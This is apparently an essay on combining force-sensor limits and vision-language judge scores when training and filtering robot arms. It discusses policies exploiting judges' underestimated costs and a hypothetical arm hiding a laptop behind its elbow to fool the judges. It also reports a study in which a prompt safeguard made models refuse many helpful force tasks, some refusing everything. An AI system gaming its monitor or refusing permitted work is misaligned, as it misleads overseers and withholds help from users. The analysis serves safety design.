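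They allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and none of 30 trials returned one. This rules out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the result only just supports the claim. In single runs with five increasingly strict limits, their method met all five, while the same kind of training without the margin missed the two strictest.

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, and Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in use resemble those in the test. A robot's judge that never detected laptops could pass the same test with a very low average cost. The designer would have to run the test on outcomes that a person or sensor had checked.

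#### Harm that nobody can undo

If the judge underrates the danger to a mug, the designer can correct the score after the first mug breaks, but the same error about a person's hand would be discovered only after an injury. A margin for irreversible harm gives the designer time to find such errors while the arm still behaves cautiously. This argument is weaker for property, because the expected loss can include the full price of replacing the laptop.

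#### A policy that searches for the judge's mistakes

The strongest reason for adding a margin is that training favours behaviour whose cost the judge underestimates. Suppose the arm can choose among ten equally rewarding routes, each with a true cost of 0.3. The judge's score for each route has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.15 on average. With 100 such routes, that average falls to about 0.05, although every route still has a true cost of 0.3.

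Reinforcement learning tries far more than 100 variations, so calibration on episodes from an old policy can be badly wrong for a new one. The new policy has moved towards frames with low scores, which include frames the judge scored low by mistake as well as safe scenes. The calibration, like the false-alarm rate, needs to be rechecked as the policy changes.

A constant margin doesn't change which route looks best. Adding 0.1 to every step of a 200-step episode has the same effect as lowering the budget by 20. The noise buffer that Tayal and Nambi add to their critic's threshold is also the same for every frame. To discourage the policy from exploiting errors, the margin has to be larger where errors are more likely, which again requires a useful estimate of uncertainty.

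### Does conservative training reduce harm?

The most direct robot evidence comes from conservative safety critics, which predate vision-language judges. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic $Q_C$ to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong predictions, its training objective contained this term:

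$$\alpha\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q_C] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_C]\bigr)$$

Minimising the term raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy prefers and lowers it for actions already in the data. If the policy starts to favour an action because its predicted risk is mistakenly low, the term raises that prediction. Before each move, the robot sampled up to 100 candidate actions to look for one with a predicted risk below a threshold.

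Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments, including a Franka arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot walking without falling. The method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods and earned similar or better rewards. A baseline that estimated uncertainty from several critics also reached almost zero failures, but later in training.

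Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Some failures occurred even with a limit of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Small overestimates also add up over time. In the theoretical analysis, an average overestimate of $\Delta$ tightens the failure limit by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 0.0001 tightens it by 0.01, a third of the 0.03 limit in the main experiments.

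This critic learned from the simulator's true record of failures. If it learned from a judge's scores instead, it would still raise its estimates for untried actions. But once the arm had carried the glass over the laptop and the judge had scored the pass as safe, training on that score would lower the estimate for that action.

#### Combining several judges

Language-model researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: take the average, take the lowest reward, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. For costs, the second method takes the highest score and the third adds the multiple of the variance, as the table shows for the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

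| Rule | Cost at one step | Total over 100 steps | Budget of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 30 | Met |
| Mean plus variance | 0.35 | 35 | Met |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 0.52 | 52 | Exceeded |
| Highest score | 0.60 | 60 | Exceeded |

The mean isn't conservative, because one judge that badly underrates a danger can lower it enough for the policy to exploit. Using the highest score protects the laptop if at least one judge scores the danger highly, but it also lets a single judge that overrates the danger set the cost. Adding judges can raise that cost but never lower it.

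*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced this kind of exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs generalised better than those that differed only in the final stage of training. For a robot, judges from different model families would therefore probably be more useful than three copies of one judge with different prompts, although they may still all overlook a laptop that is mostly outside the frame.

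Later work has kept the idea and tried to reduce the computation it needs. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes the memory and computation that ensembles require and seeks to estimate uncertainty from a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network, and notes that a single reward model can keep systematic biases. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the lowest estimate across an ensemble. All this work concerns written answers, and no study appears to have trained a robot arm on a judge's cost with and without such a margin.

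### How a margin can make the arm less safe

A margin for uncertainty can make the arm avoid a harmless scene and choose a dangerous one. Suppose ten judges score two routes. On a familiar route, their scores have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.02. On an unfamiliar one, nine judges give 0 and one gives 1, so the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30. With a margin of one standard deviation ($k = 1$), the costs are 0.37 and 0.40, so the arm takes the familiar route, which is three and a half times as dangerous if the means are correct. It also collects no experience on the unfamiliar route that could show it to be safe.

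Adding a margin for uncertainty may also make the arm stop doing its task. If the judge's scores average 0.02 over 200 safe steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the false-alarm floor is 4, which is within a budget of 5. Adding one standard deviation to each step's score raises the floor to 14, so no policy that needs 200 steps at the table can meet the budget.

A policy can also lower its cost by making the camera view easier to read. Sometimes this is useful, as when the arm stops blocking the view of the glass. But the arm could also hide the laptop behind its elbow, so that every judge confidently scores the scene as safe. The mean and the margin would both fall, even though the danger is the same. A fixed camera above the table would make it harder to hide objects, and the designer could apply a minimum cost whenever the judge can't locate an object that was in view earlier.

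The margin also affects the balance between harms. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which concerns autonomous vehicles, points out that an assumption can be conservative for one measure of reliability and not for another. At the table, a higher semantic cost protects the laptop, but if the path around the laptop runs close to a person's hand, the same margin increases the risk of injury. The designer therefore needs to check the measured cost too after adding a margin to the judge's cost.

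### Trust the judge less, or ask a person?

A designer could instead give the judge's score less weight when the judge is unsure. VLM-Safe-RL's confidence gate, which Tetteh and Fleming tested, does this to a reward bonus. That is cautious, because the policy gets less reward for behaviour that may not be safe. But applying the same reduction to a cost weakens the penalty for such behaviour. If the weight falls to a half because the judge can't see the water, the judge's cost for flying the glass over the laptop drops from 0.3 to 0.15.

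A better method moves an unreliable score towards the usual rate of harm in similar scenes. If that rate is 0.1 and the judge's score gets half the weight, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.055. This corrects overconfident low scores as well as high ones, but the designer needs records from similar scenes to know the usual rate.

Asking a person can remove the uncertainty. Carrying a full glass over the laptop has an expected loss of 40, and carrying an empty one has none. Suppose the detour costs 5 in lost time. If the glass is equally likely to be full or empty, the arm should take the detour. If someone can say which it is, the arm needs the detour only half the time, which lowers the average cost from 5 to 2.5. Asking is therefore not worthwhile if the interruption costs more than 2.5.

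When the judge is 99% sure the glass is empty, the same calculation gives a value of only 0.35 for an answer, so the arm would rarely ask, even when the judge is wrong. To find mistakes the judge is confident about, the designer has to send a person some randomly chosen frames as well as the doubtful ones. Nobody can answer a question at every training step, but the designer can use a few hundred answers to recalibrate the judge between updates.

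Gaus and colleagues measured how much deferring to a fallback can help. On EGO4D, their classifier was wrong on 36.5% of all predictions, but on only 19.9% of its most confident tenth. If each deferral costs 1, acting on that tenth and deferring on the rest has a lower average cost than always acting when a mistake costs more than about 2.6. When a mistake costs more than about 5, always deferring has the lowest average cost, because even the most confident predictions are wrong about one time in five.

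A comparison of seven ways of estimating uncertainty found that their decisions agreed at least 97.8% of the time once they were matched for how often the robot acted. The threshold for acting mattered far more. In a simple simulation, letting the robot act more often raised the collision rate from 7.2% to 35.2%. These rates don't describe a real robot, because the simulation used an arbitrary rule to convert activity labels into left, straight or right. The fallback also mattered, since costs and collisions rose substantially when the robot drove straight ahead instead of waiting. For the table-clearing arm, waiting is a good fallback when the arm is above bare wood, but a poor one when it is above the laptop.

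Their results also suggest a check before using any of these methods. The uncertainty scores became a stable guide to errors only once the classifier's accuracy reached about 33%, 58% and 70% on three different datasets. Because the threshold varies, the designer has to test on labelled robot frames whether the judge's low-confidence scores are wrong more often than its high-confidence ones.

### Do force readings need a margin too?

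Force readings also contain errors, but the designer can measure many of them by hanging known weights from the gripper. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 N, lowering a limit of 50 N to 46 N covers the error in about 98% of single readings. Zhang and colleagues recommend reliable force sensing and limits that account for the probability of rare, damaging spikes.

A measured peak force already includes part of the margin, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings during a steady press and each has an independent error of about 1 N, the recorded peak will be about 3.2 N above the true force on average. Adding a further margin would partly count the same noise twice.

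A margin can't make up for a missing measurement, such as a forearm collision that the wrist sensor doesn't register. A judge that is confident and wrong causes the same problem for the semantic cost.

In simulation, a policy may exploit contacts whose force the physics engine underestimates, just as it may exploit frames to which a judge assigns too low a cost. The designer can simulate the same contact with several plausible stiffness values and time steps, then use the spread of the resulting forces as $\sigma$.

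The larger uncertainty is often how much force the object can withstand. If three judges give a mug limits of 10, 20 and 30 N, their mean is 20 N and their standard deviation is about 8 N. A cautious limit subtracts the standard deviation from the mean instead of adding it, which gives 12 N, so the arm has to grip the mug more gently until the mug's actual limit is known.

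## Which signal should decide when the two disagree?

An accurate force sensor and a well-calibrated judge can still disagree, because the sensor measures force and the judge rates what the camera shows. Suppose the arm pulls the handle of a drawer in the table with 60 N, above the 50 N limit, while the judge rates the scene safe. The drawer may be stuck, in which case a firm pull will open it, or a child's finger may be caught inside, where the camera can't see it.

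The opposite disagreement can happen when the arm carries a glass. The force sensor measures nothing unusual, but the judge flags the scene as unsafe, perhaps because the glass is full and above an open laptop. The flag may also be a false alarm, for example if a shelf over the laptop would catch the water.

The designer could give one signal a veto. Under a measured veto, excessive force stops the arm regardless of the judge's output, while a flag from the judge can't stop it alone. A semantic veto reverses these roles. Another option is a strict priority order, which minimises one cost first and uses the other only to break ties.

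| Rule | Stuck drawer | Trapped finger | Glass above laptop | Glass above shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best action* | *Pull* | *Stop* | *Stop or detour* | *Continue* |
| Measured veto | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Semantic veto | Pulls | Pulls | Stops | Stops |
| Either may forbid | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Both must forbid | Pulls | Pulls | Continues | Continues |
| Strict priority order | Stops | Stops | Detours | Detours |
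| Ask a person | Waits, then pulls | Waits, then lets go | Waits, then detours | Waits, then continues |

Every rule except asking a person gets exactly two of the four cases right. No rule that uses only these two flags can do better, because the stuck drawer and the trapped finger produce the same pair of flags, and so do the two glasses. The rules differ in which mistakes they make. The arm prevents both harms but fails at two harmless tasks if either signal is enough to block an action, whereas it completes those tasks but hurts the child and risks the laptop if blocking requires both signals.

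The priority order gives the same results whichever signal comes first, because here stopping or taking a detour lowers one cost without raising the other. A person can get all four cases right, but only by looking inside the drawer and answering in time. Otherwise the designer must decide which mistakes are worse or find another measurement that separates the cases.

### The case for measurement

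A force reading has a known unit and arrives within about a millisecond. The designer can also check it against damage by pressing spare mugs until they crack and recording the force. A judge's score has no natural unit, takes much longer to produce, and is harder to test against harms that rarely happen.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, give measurement the last word when the force is high. About once a second, a vision-language model uses camera images, the instruction and the force readings to choose how stiff the arm should be. The controller runs a thousand times a second and scales that choice:

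$$K_{\text{final}} = \alpha\, K_{\text{model}}, \qquad 0.2 \le \alpha \le 1$$

When the measured force exceeds a safe threshold, $\alpha$ falls and the arm softens, even if the model specifies high stiffness. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, a low force reading never makes the arm stiffer than the model specified. The method had fewer force violations and higher success rates than the underlying VLAs in simulation and on a real robot.

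Because $\alpha$ never falls below 0.2, this isn't quite a veto. Suppose the model sets a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the arm's target is 20 cm beyond the point where the drawer jams. The arm would pull with 200 N at full stiffness and 200 × 0.2 = 40 N at its softest, which is still above the 30 N that the study gives as an example of a safe threshold.

A safe rating from the judge is also weak evidence that a hard pull is safe, because a judge that can't see the finger will rate the drawer as safe whether or not the finger is there. *TaF-VLA* (2026) describes standard VLAs, which also rely on cameras, as "force-blind".

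An accurate number can still be irrelevant. Brunke and colleagues' experiments with a real arm show this, although their system measures positions and distances instead of force. When the arm held a dry sponge near some books, a filter based only on geometry eliminated all violations. When the arm held a cup of water in the same scene, the filter barely helped, with violations in 65.0% of time steps compared with 70.4% without it.

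A force limit also applies equally to useful and harmful forces. The reading can be 60 N whether the drawer is stuck or a finger is caught in it.

### The case for the judge

A judge can flag a hazard before anything irreversible happens, and it can cover harms that involve no unusual force. In a kitchen, Brunke and colleagues' filter stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. The arm could have placed either object gently and still started a fire or caused an explosion.

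Either a semantic rule or a collision limit can forbid an action in the filter, but the rule about keeping a cup level only adds a penalty, because making it absolute could leave the calculation with no solution. If the arm can avoid an obstacle only by tilting the cup, it will tilt the cup. This order of priority gives less protection against spilling the water by tilting than against other ways of spilling it.

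The semantic signal can also determine which of two physically similar contacts is allowed. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person steers a humanoid robot towards one of two neighbouring switches. A filter lets the tool approach the correct switch and blocks it from the other, although force readings would probably be the same for both. The filter changed 8.45% of the operator's eligible commands in one arrangement and 26.78% in another. These percentages don't show how many accidents it prevented.

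A drawback of giving a judge a veto is that each false alarm stops the robot. When Brunke and colleagues asked a language model for constraints one at a time, 60% of its answers were correct, and it found 99% of the true constraints. With a simpler prompt that asked for all the constraints at once, only 29% were correct, and it found 78% of the true ones. How the designer queries a judge can therefore determine whether its vetoes are reliable enough to tolerate.

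A veto doesn't always slow the robot down. In a user study, people steering the arm to move a bottle completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent violating constraints fell from 5% to zero. People may be able to steer less carefully when the filter handles the constraints. The study tested only one task, though, and a person can steer around a false constraint where a learned policy may not.

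#### When the judge picks the obstacle

In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle from the instruction and the scene. Depth cameras then locate it, and a filter changes the VLA's commands only as much as needed to keep the gripper away from it. The paper tests this on 1,600 simulated episodes with household obstacles near the target or in the arm's path.

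| Measure | VLA alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, gripper can't rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Task success, gripper can't rotate | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| No collision, full movement | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, full movement | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Task success on the long tasks, full movement | 54.3% | 46.3% |

Avoiding collisions usually helped the arm finish its task, because a fallen obstacle can block the target. On most tasks, the filter therefore made the arm safer without making it less useful, though success fell on the long ones.

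The guarantee depends on both the judge and the measurement being right. If the judge names the milk carton when the wine glass is in the way, the filter keeps an accurate distance from the carton but does not protect the glass. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, wrong locations, and processing that made obstacles look smaller than they were. Some also happened because the filter covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. The system has no force sensor, so when the judge is wrong, nothing stops the arm after contact. A force limit would add a second safeguard at that point.

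Naming one obstacle avoids the opposite mistake, in which the arm treats every object as forbidden and can't pick up the cup it was sent for. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes a similar approach in simulated block and wiping tasks. The instruction names one or two objects the robot must not hit, and the robot may hit the others.

When a veto makes the robot fail, the designer needs to know why. *From Words to Safety* (2025), on robot navigation, counts two kinds of timeout separately. In the first, cautious perception enlarges the forbidden area until the robot can't reach its goal. In the second, a path exists but the filter keeps overriding the policy. For the table-clearing arm, better object recognition might fix the first problem, while the second would need a different filter or more training.

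### A safeguard that blocks help as well as harm

The hardest cases are when a helpful action and a harmful one need similar forces. For example, setting a dislocated wrist and breaking a wrist both take a strong pull. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested whether a semantic safeguard can tell such actions apart.

Three vision-language models were given an image and asked to plan the forces and torques a robot should apply. The helpful tasks were setting a wrist, massaging a neck and making a first surgical incision. The harmful ones were breaking the wrist, strangling the neck and stabbing a man. The safeguard was text added to the prompt, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a person or allow harm through inaction. The text told the model to give no valid plan if it believed the answer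 might break this law. A separate test asked for gripping forces, with milder versions of the harmful tasks.

| Share of answers that included force | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Force plans for harmful tasks | 53% | 19% |
| Force plans for helpful tasks | 50% | about 38% |
| Grips for harmful tasks | 67% | 1.7% |
| Grips for helpful tasks | 91% | 45% |

The safeguard reduced harmful answers more than helpful ones. It cut harmful force plans by nearly two-thirds and helpful ones by about a quarter. For grips, it removed almost all the harmful answers and half the helpful ones. Whether the safeguard is worth using depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 100 is harmful, the grip safeguard blocks about 70 helpful grips for each harmful one, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful grip is more than 70 times as bad as a refusal to help.

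The models behind these averages differed widely. For helpful grips, GPT-4.1 Mini kept answering every request, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 99% to 35%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to zero. In a preliminary test, some of OpenAI's reasoning models refused every request, helpful or harmful. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may separate helpful from harmful tasks better.

The safeguard, a prompt that asks the model not to hurt anyone, also didn't limit how much force a model requested once it had decided to answer. Claude's average magnitude on helpful tasks roughly doubled with the safeguard, from 9.4 to 18.5. This increase may mean little because, as Xie and colleagues explain, few of Claude's answers remained, which made the average unstable, and it sometimes tried to break the robot's own wrist instead of the person's.

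No robot moved in this study, and nobody measured a force. An answer counted as forceful if its planned magnitude, which had no specified unit, was above 5 or if it included any grip. The results therefore show how often the models planned force, not whether a massage would have been comfortable or a grip would have bruised someone. A robot that did these tasks would need both a judge to recognise the task and a separate force limit for each part of the body.

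### How to train with a priority order

Lagrangian training with separate budgets doesn't rank one cost above the other. If the designer wants force to take priority over the judge, or the reverse, the training method has to encode that order. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) does this by arranging the objectives in a graph. An arrow from one objective to another means the policy may improve the second only if it doesn't give up too much of the first.

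A chain of arrows, such as force → judge → task, gives a priority order. If the force and judge objectives each have an arrow to the task but none to each other, the graph is equivalent to a CMDP with separate budgets. Each arrow also has a slack $\delta$, which is the amount of the earlier objective that the policy may give up:

$$\max_\pi V_i^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_w^* - V_w^\pi \le \delta_w \ \text{ for every earlier objective } w$$

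Here $V_w^\pi$ is the expected total of objective $w$ under policy $\pi$, with costs counted as negative rewards, and $V_w^*$ is the best total the policy could achieve given the objectives before $w$.

With zero slack, the chain works through the three routes for the glass like this:

1. The lowest possible measured cost is 0, so the route past the mug is out.
2. Among the rest, the lowest semantic cost is 0, so the route over the laptop is out.
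3. The clear route has the highest reward of what remains, so the arm takes it.

If a box blocks the clear route, the arm stays where it is, because standing still has neither cost.

#### Why a strict order needs slack

Suppose the arm is holding a glass above a laptop. The quick path away brushes a dry sponge, while the slow path avoids all contact but keeps the glass above the laptop for three more seconds. If the arm minimizes contact force first, with no slack, it takes the slow path, because even the lightest touch outweighs any amount of danger to the laptop. A little slack on the force objective lets it take the quick path and brush the sponge.

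Wray and colleagues saw the same effect with a real robot in a home. It had to monitor one region, avoid another and reach a goal, in that order of priority. With no slack, it entered the region it was supposed to avoid, because monitoring came first. Once they gave the monitoring objective some slack, the robot stayed out of that region on its way to the goal.

Slack also handles a judge's false alarms better than a fixed budget does, because the designer measures it from the lowest achievable cost instead of from zero. In the earlier example, false alarms alone added 10 units to every episode, so no policy could meet a semantic budget of 5. A slack of 1.3 would permit a total of 11.3, the budget that allowed two dangerous steps, and some policy can always meet a limit set this way. However, if every available policy is dangerous, the constraint still permits the least dangerous one. A designer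 who would rather the arm do nothing needs to include standing still among the options or add an absolute limit.

#### Turning the order into a penalty

Limiting the total directly is difficult, so Wray and colleagues limit each action. For a discount factor $\gamma$, the slack for one action is $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$. The penalty is

$$C_w(s,a) = \max\bigl(0,\ -A_w^*(s,a) - \eta_w\bigr)$$

where $-A_w^*(s,a)$ is the amount by which action $a$ worsens objective $w$ compared with the best action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 10$, the slack per action is 0.1. An action that adds 0.05 to the expected measured cost has no penalty. One that adds 0.3 exceeds the slack by 0.2.

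The multiplier on this penalty has to be large enough that violating the constraint never gives a better score than obeying it. If the forbidden action would earn 0.15 more than the best permitted one, the multiplier must be at least 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. Ordinary Lagrangian training lets a policy accept the penalty in exchange for more reward, but here the penalty is large enough to rule the action out. The penalty doesn't change the score of an action within the slack.

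The algorithm, which extends the training method PPO, learns the objectives in order and uses a critic for each one to calculate the penalties for later objectives. Errors in an early critic can therefore affect every objective after it. If a judge that overlooks laptops comes first, it will restrict the arm in the wrong places before the force cost is applied. The proof also assumes exact values, which a neural network only approximates. Wray and colleagues tested the method only on navigation, with no force sensor or judge.

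A filter can also use a priority order during operation. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) describes a handheld robotic tool whose safety constraints sometimes require movements that its motors can't make. In that case, the program relaxes the safety constraints and keeps the motor limits. The motors couldn't carry out the safer command anyway, and trying might damage the robot, so physical limits of this kind should come first whichever signal the designer trusts more.

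### How likely is harm when the signals disagree?

Whether to obey a flag depends on the probability of harm, the size of the damage and the cost of stopping. Suppose the glass is about to cause harm in 1% of cases. The judge flags 90% of these and 5% of harmless ones. In 1,000 cases, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones, so

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{9}{9 + 49.5} \approx 0.15$$

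About 85% of the flags are false alarms. The arm should still obey one if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flag}) \times \text{damage} > \text{value lost by stopping}$$

If stopping costs 5, the arm should stop when the possible damage exceeds about 33. For a laptop worth 1,000, the expected loss is about 154, so the arm should stop even though the judge is probably wrong. For a mug worth 5, the expected loss is 0.77, so the arm should carry on.

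Asking a person about every flag would mean about 58 questions per 1,000 cases, of which 9 would involve real danger. That is reasonable to protect a laptop if each answer takes a few seconds, but not to protect a mug. The arm should also move the glass away from the laptop before asking.

#### What a low force reading changes

Including the force sensor is easier with odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the two signals make independent errors, each reading multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that reading occurs when there is harm divided by how often it occurs when there isn't. The judge's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds from 1/99 to about 0.18.

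Suppose the judge flags a crushed hand at the same rates, but the force sensor reads almost nothing. If the sensor misses 5% of crushing and correctly reads low in 99% of other cases, the likelihood ratio for a low reading is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. The odds fall to about 0.009, and the probability of a crushed hand drops from 15% to 0.9%.

The same low reading leaves the probability of a spill at 15%, because the sensor reads low above the laptop whether or not water is about to spill, which makes the ratio 1. A general rule that the sensor overrules the judge would work for hands, where a low reading is strong evidence against crushing, but it would be wrong for laptops.

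#### What a silent judge changes

The drawer is the opposite case. Suppose a finger is caught in one pull in 1,000. The force is high in 95% of those pulls, but also in 10% of the others, because drawers often stick, so a high reading has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If the judge detects a caught finger half the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of other pulls, the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. When the force is high and the judge raises no alarm, the probability of a caught finger is therefore about 0.5%.

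The drawer is almost certainly just stuck. But if stopping has a cost of 5, pulling harder is justified only if an injured finger is assigned a cost below 1,000, the price of one laptop. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the arm should stop, and the designer doesn't need to set an exact cost for the injury. If nobody could be near the drawer and the worst outcome were a broken handle worth 20, the arm should keep pulling.

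After stopping, the arm can collect better evidence by easing the drawer back, looking inside with another camera, or asking someone. It should need more than the judge's failure to see a finger before it pulls harder. For example, it could confirm that the drawer is empty and use a higher limit that the designer has already tested on that drawer.

#### Measurements that can cancel a false alarm

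Force can't tell whether water will reach the laptop, but geometry sometimes can. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, use the example of a shelf between a cup of water and a laptop. A model first rates the severity of holding one object near another, from 0 to just under 1, in each of six directions. The program then compares the straight-line distance $d_{\text{straight}}$ between the two with the shortest path around obstacles, $d_{\text{path}}$, and scales the severity $w$:

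$$u = w \times \frac{d_{\text{straight}}}{d_{\text{path}}}$$

With nothing in between, the ratio is about 1. If the shelf doubles the length of the path, a severity of 0.99 falls to about 0.5. The program converts $u$ to a cost using

$$\phi(u) = 50u + (10^6 - 50)\,u^{200}$$

The second term is negligible until $u$ is close to 1. A severity of 0.5 gives a cost of 25, 0.95 gives about 83, and 0.99 gives about 134,000. The cost also falls with distance from the laptop. The semantic cost is therefore a soft preference in most scenes and almost a veto in the worst ones, while collision limits are hard constraints in every scene. Here the shelf moves the cup from the near-veto group to the soft-preference group.

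In three simulated household scenes, paths planned with this cost had less exposure to semantic hazards than paths that only avoided collisions. But Lee and colleagues compared positions and didn't simulate water, and a path around the shelf's edge is only a rough guide to where a splash would go. Lee and colleagues warn that their severity scores aren't probabilities, so a designer would need to calibrate a score before multiplying it by the price of a laptop to get an expected loss.

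### A rule for each type of harm

These calculations suggest giving the veto to whichever signal is informative about the harm in question and using the other for what the first can't measure.

| Type of harm | What can forbid the action | What the other signal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Crushing or striking a person | Force above the limit for that body part | The judge can stop the approach or lower the limit, but its silence can't raise the limit |
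| Breaking an object by pressing on it | Force above the limit for that object | The judge identifies the object |
| Spill, fire or electric shock | A flag from the judge, if the expected loss exceeds the cost of stopping | Geometry can cancel the flag, but a low force reading can't |
| Touching something forbidden | Any contact or close approach | The judge or the instruction decides which objects are forbidden |
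| Scuffs and light knocks | Neither signal alone | Both add to the costs that training keeps within budget |

In the four original cases, this rule stops the arm at the trapped finger and above the open laptop, and lets it continue above the shelf if the cameras have mapped the shelf correctly. It also stops the arm at the stuck drawer until someone checks inside. This mistake is deliberate, because leaving a drawer closed is much less harmful than injuring a finger.

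The rule needs the judge to report a type of harm instead of a single danger score. The program can determine whether a low force reading is relevant from "spill, 0.8" but not from "unsafe, 0.8". The judge can also name the wrong type. If it labels a hand near a hot pan as a crushing risk, the low force reading will cancel a correct warning. When the judge has low confidence in the type, the program should use force to dismiss only the part of the risk that comes from crushing.

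The probabilities also have to come from the robot's own scenes. If harm occurs in 0.1% of cases instead of 1%, the same flag implies only about a 1.8% probability of harm, and the damage would have to exceed about 280 to justify stopping. So once a policy has learned to avoid most hazards, a larger share of the judge's flags will be false alarms, even if the judge hasn't changed.

### A force limit in operation and a semantic cost in training

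One signal can block actions during operation while another has the largest effect on training. A limit enforced in the controller rules out some actions, and the training costs determine which of the remaining actions the policy prefers.

Suppose the controller stops the arm from ever exceeding 50 N, and the measured cost is the force above 50 N. That cost is then zero in every episode. With a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, its multiplier falls by 0.01 at each update, so a starting value of 0.17 reaches zero after 17 updates. After that, only the semantic multiplier steers the policy away from the laptop. Force still matters as much as before, but the controller already enforces the limit, so training doesn't need to.

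As with any filter, though, the policy may come to rely on the limit and break the mug if the sensor fails. To prevent this, the designer can charge for the force that the proposed action would have produced:

$$c_t = \max\bigl(0,\ F_{\text{proposed}} - F_{\max}\bigr)$$

A simulator can calculate this by running the action with the limit turned off. On a real arm, multiplying the stiffness by the distance to the target gives a rough estimate.

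Training with the limit switched on also exposes the policy to the limit's side effects. If the gripper bumps the laptop's lid while carrying the glass, the limit may stop the arm above the keyboard. The policy learns to keep away from the lid because it receives a semantic cost for each step the glass stays there. A force cost for one light bump might not be enough to teach it that.

Adding a filter only after training can cause failures that the policy had no chance to learn from. Hu and colleagues found that their filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as higher above the table, and the VLA couldn't get back to its task from there. They suggest adding such positions to the training data. But filtering during training has a drawback too. Zhang and colleagues note in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that hard filters usually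 rely on cautious assumptions and so limit what a robot can explore while it learns. In simulation, where accidents do no real damage, the designer can train some episodes without the filter and the rest with it, then test the policy with the filter on, as it will run in the kitchen.
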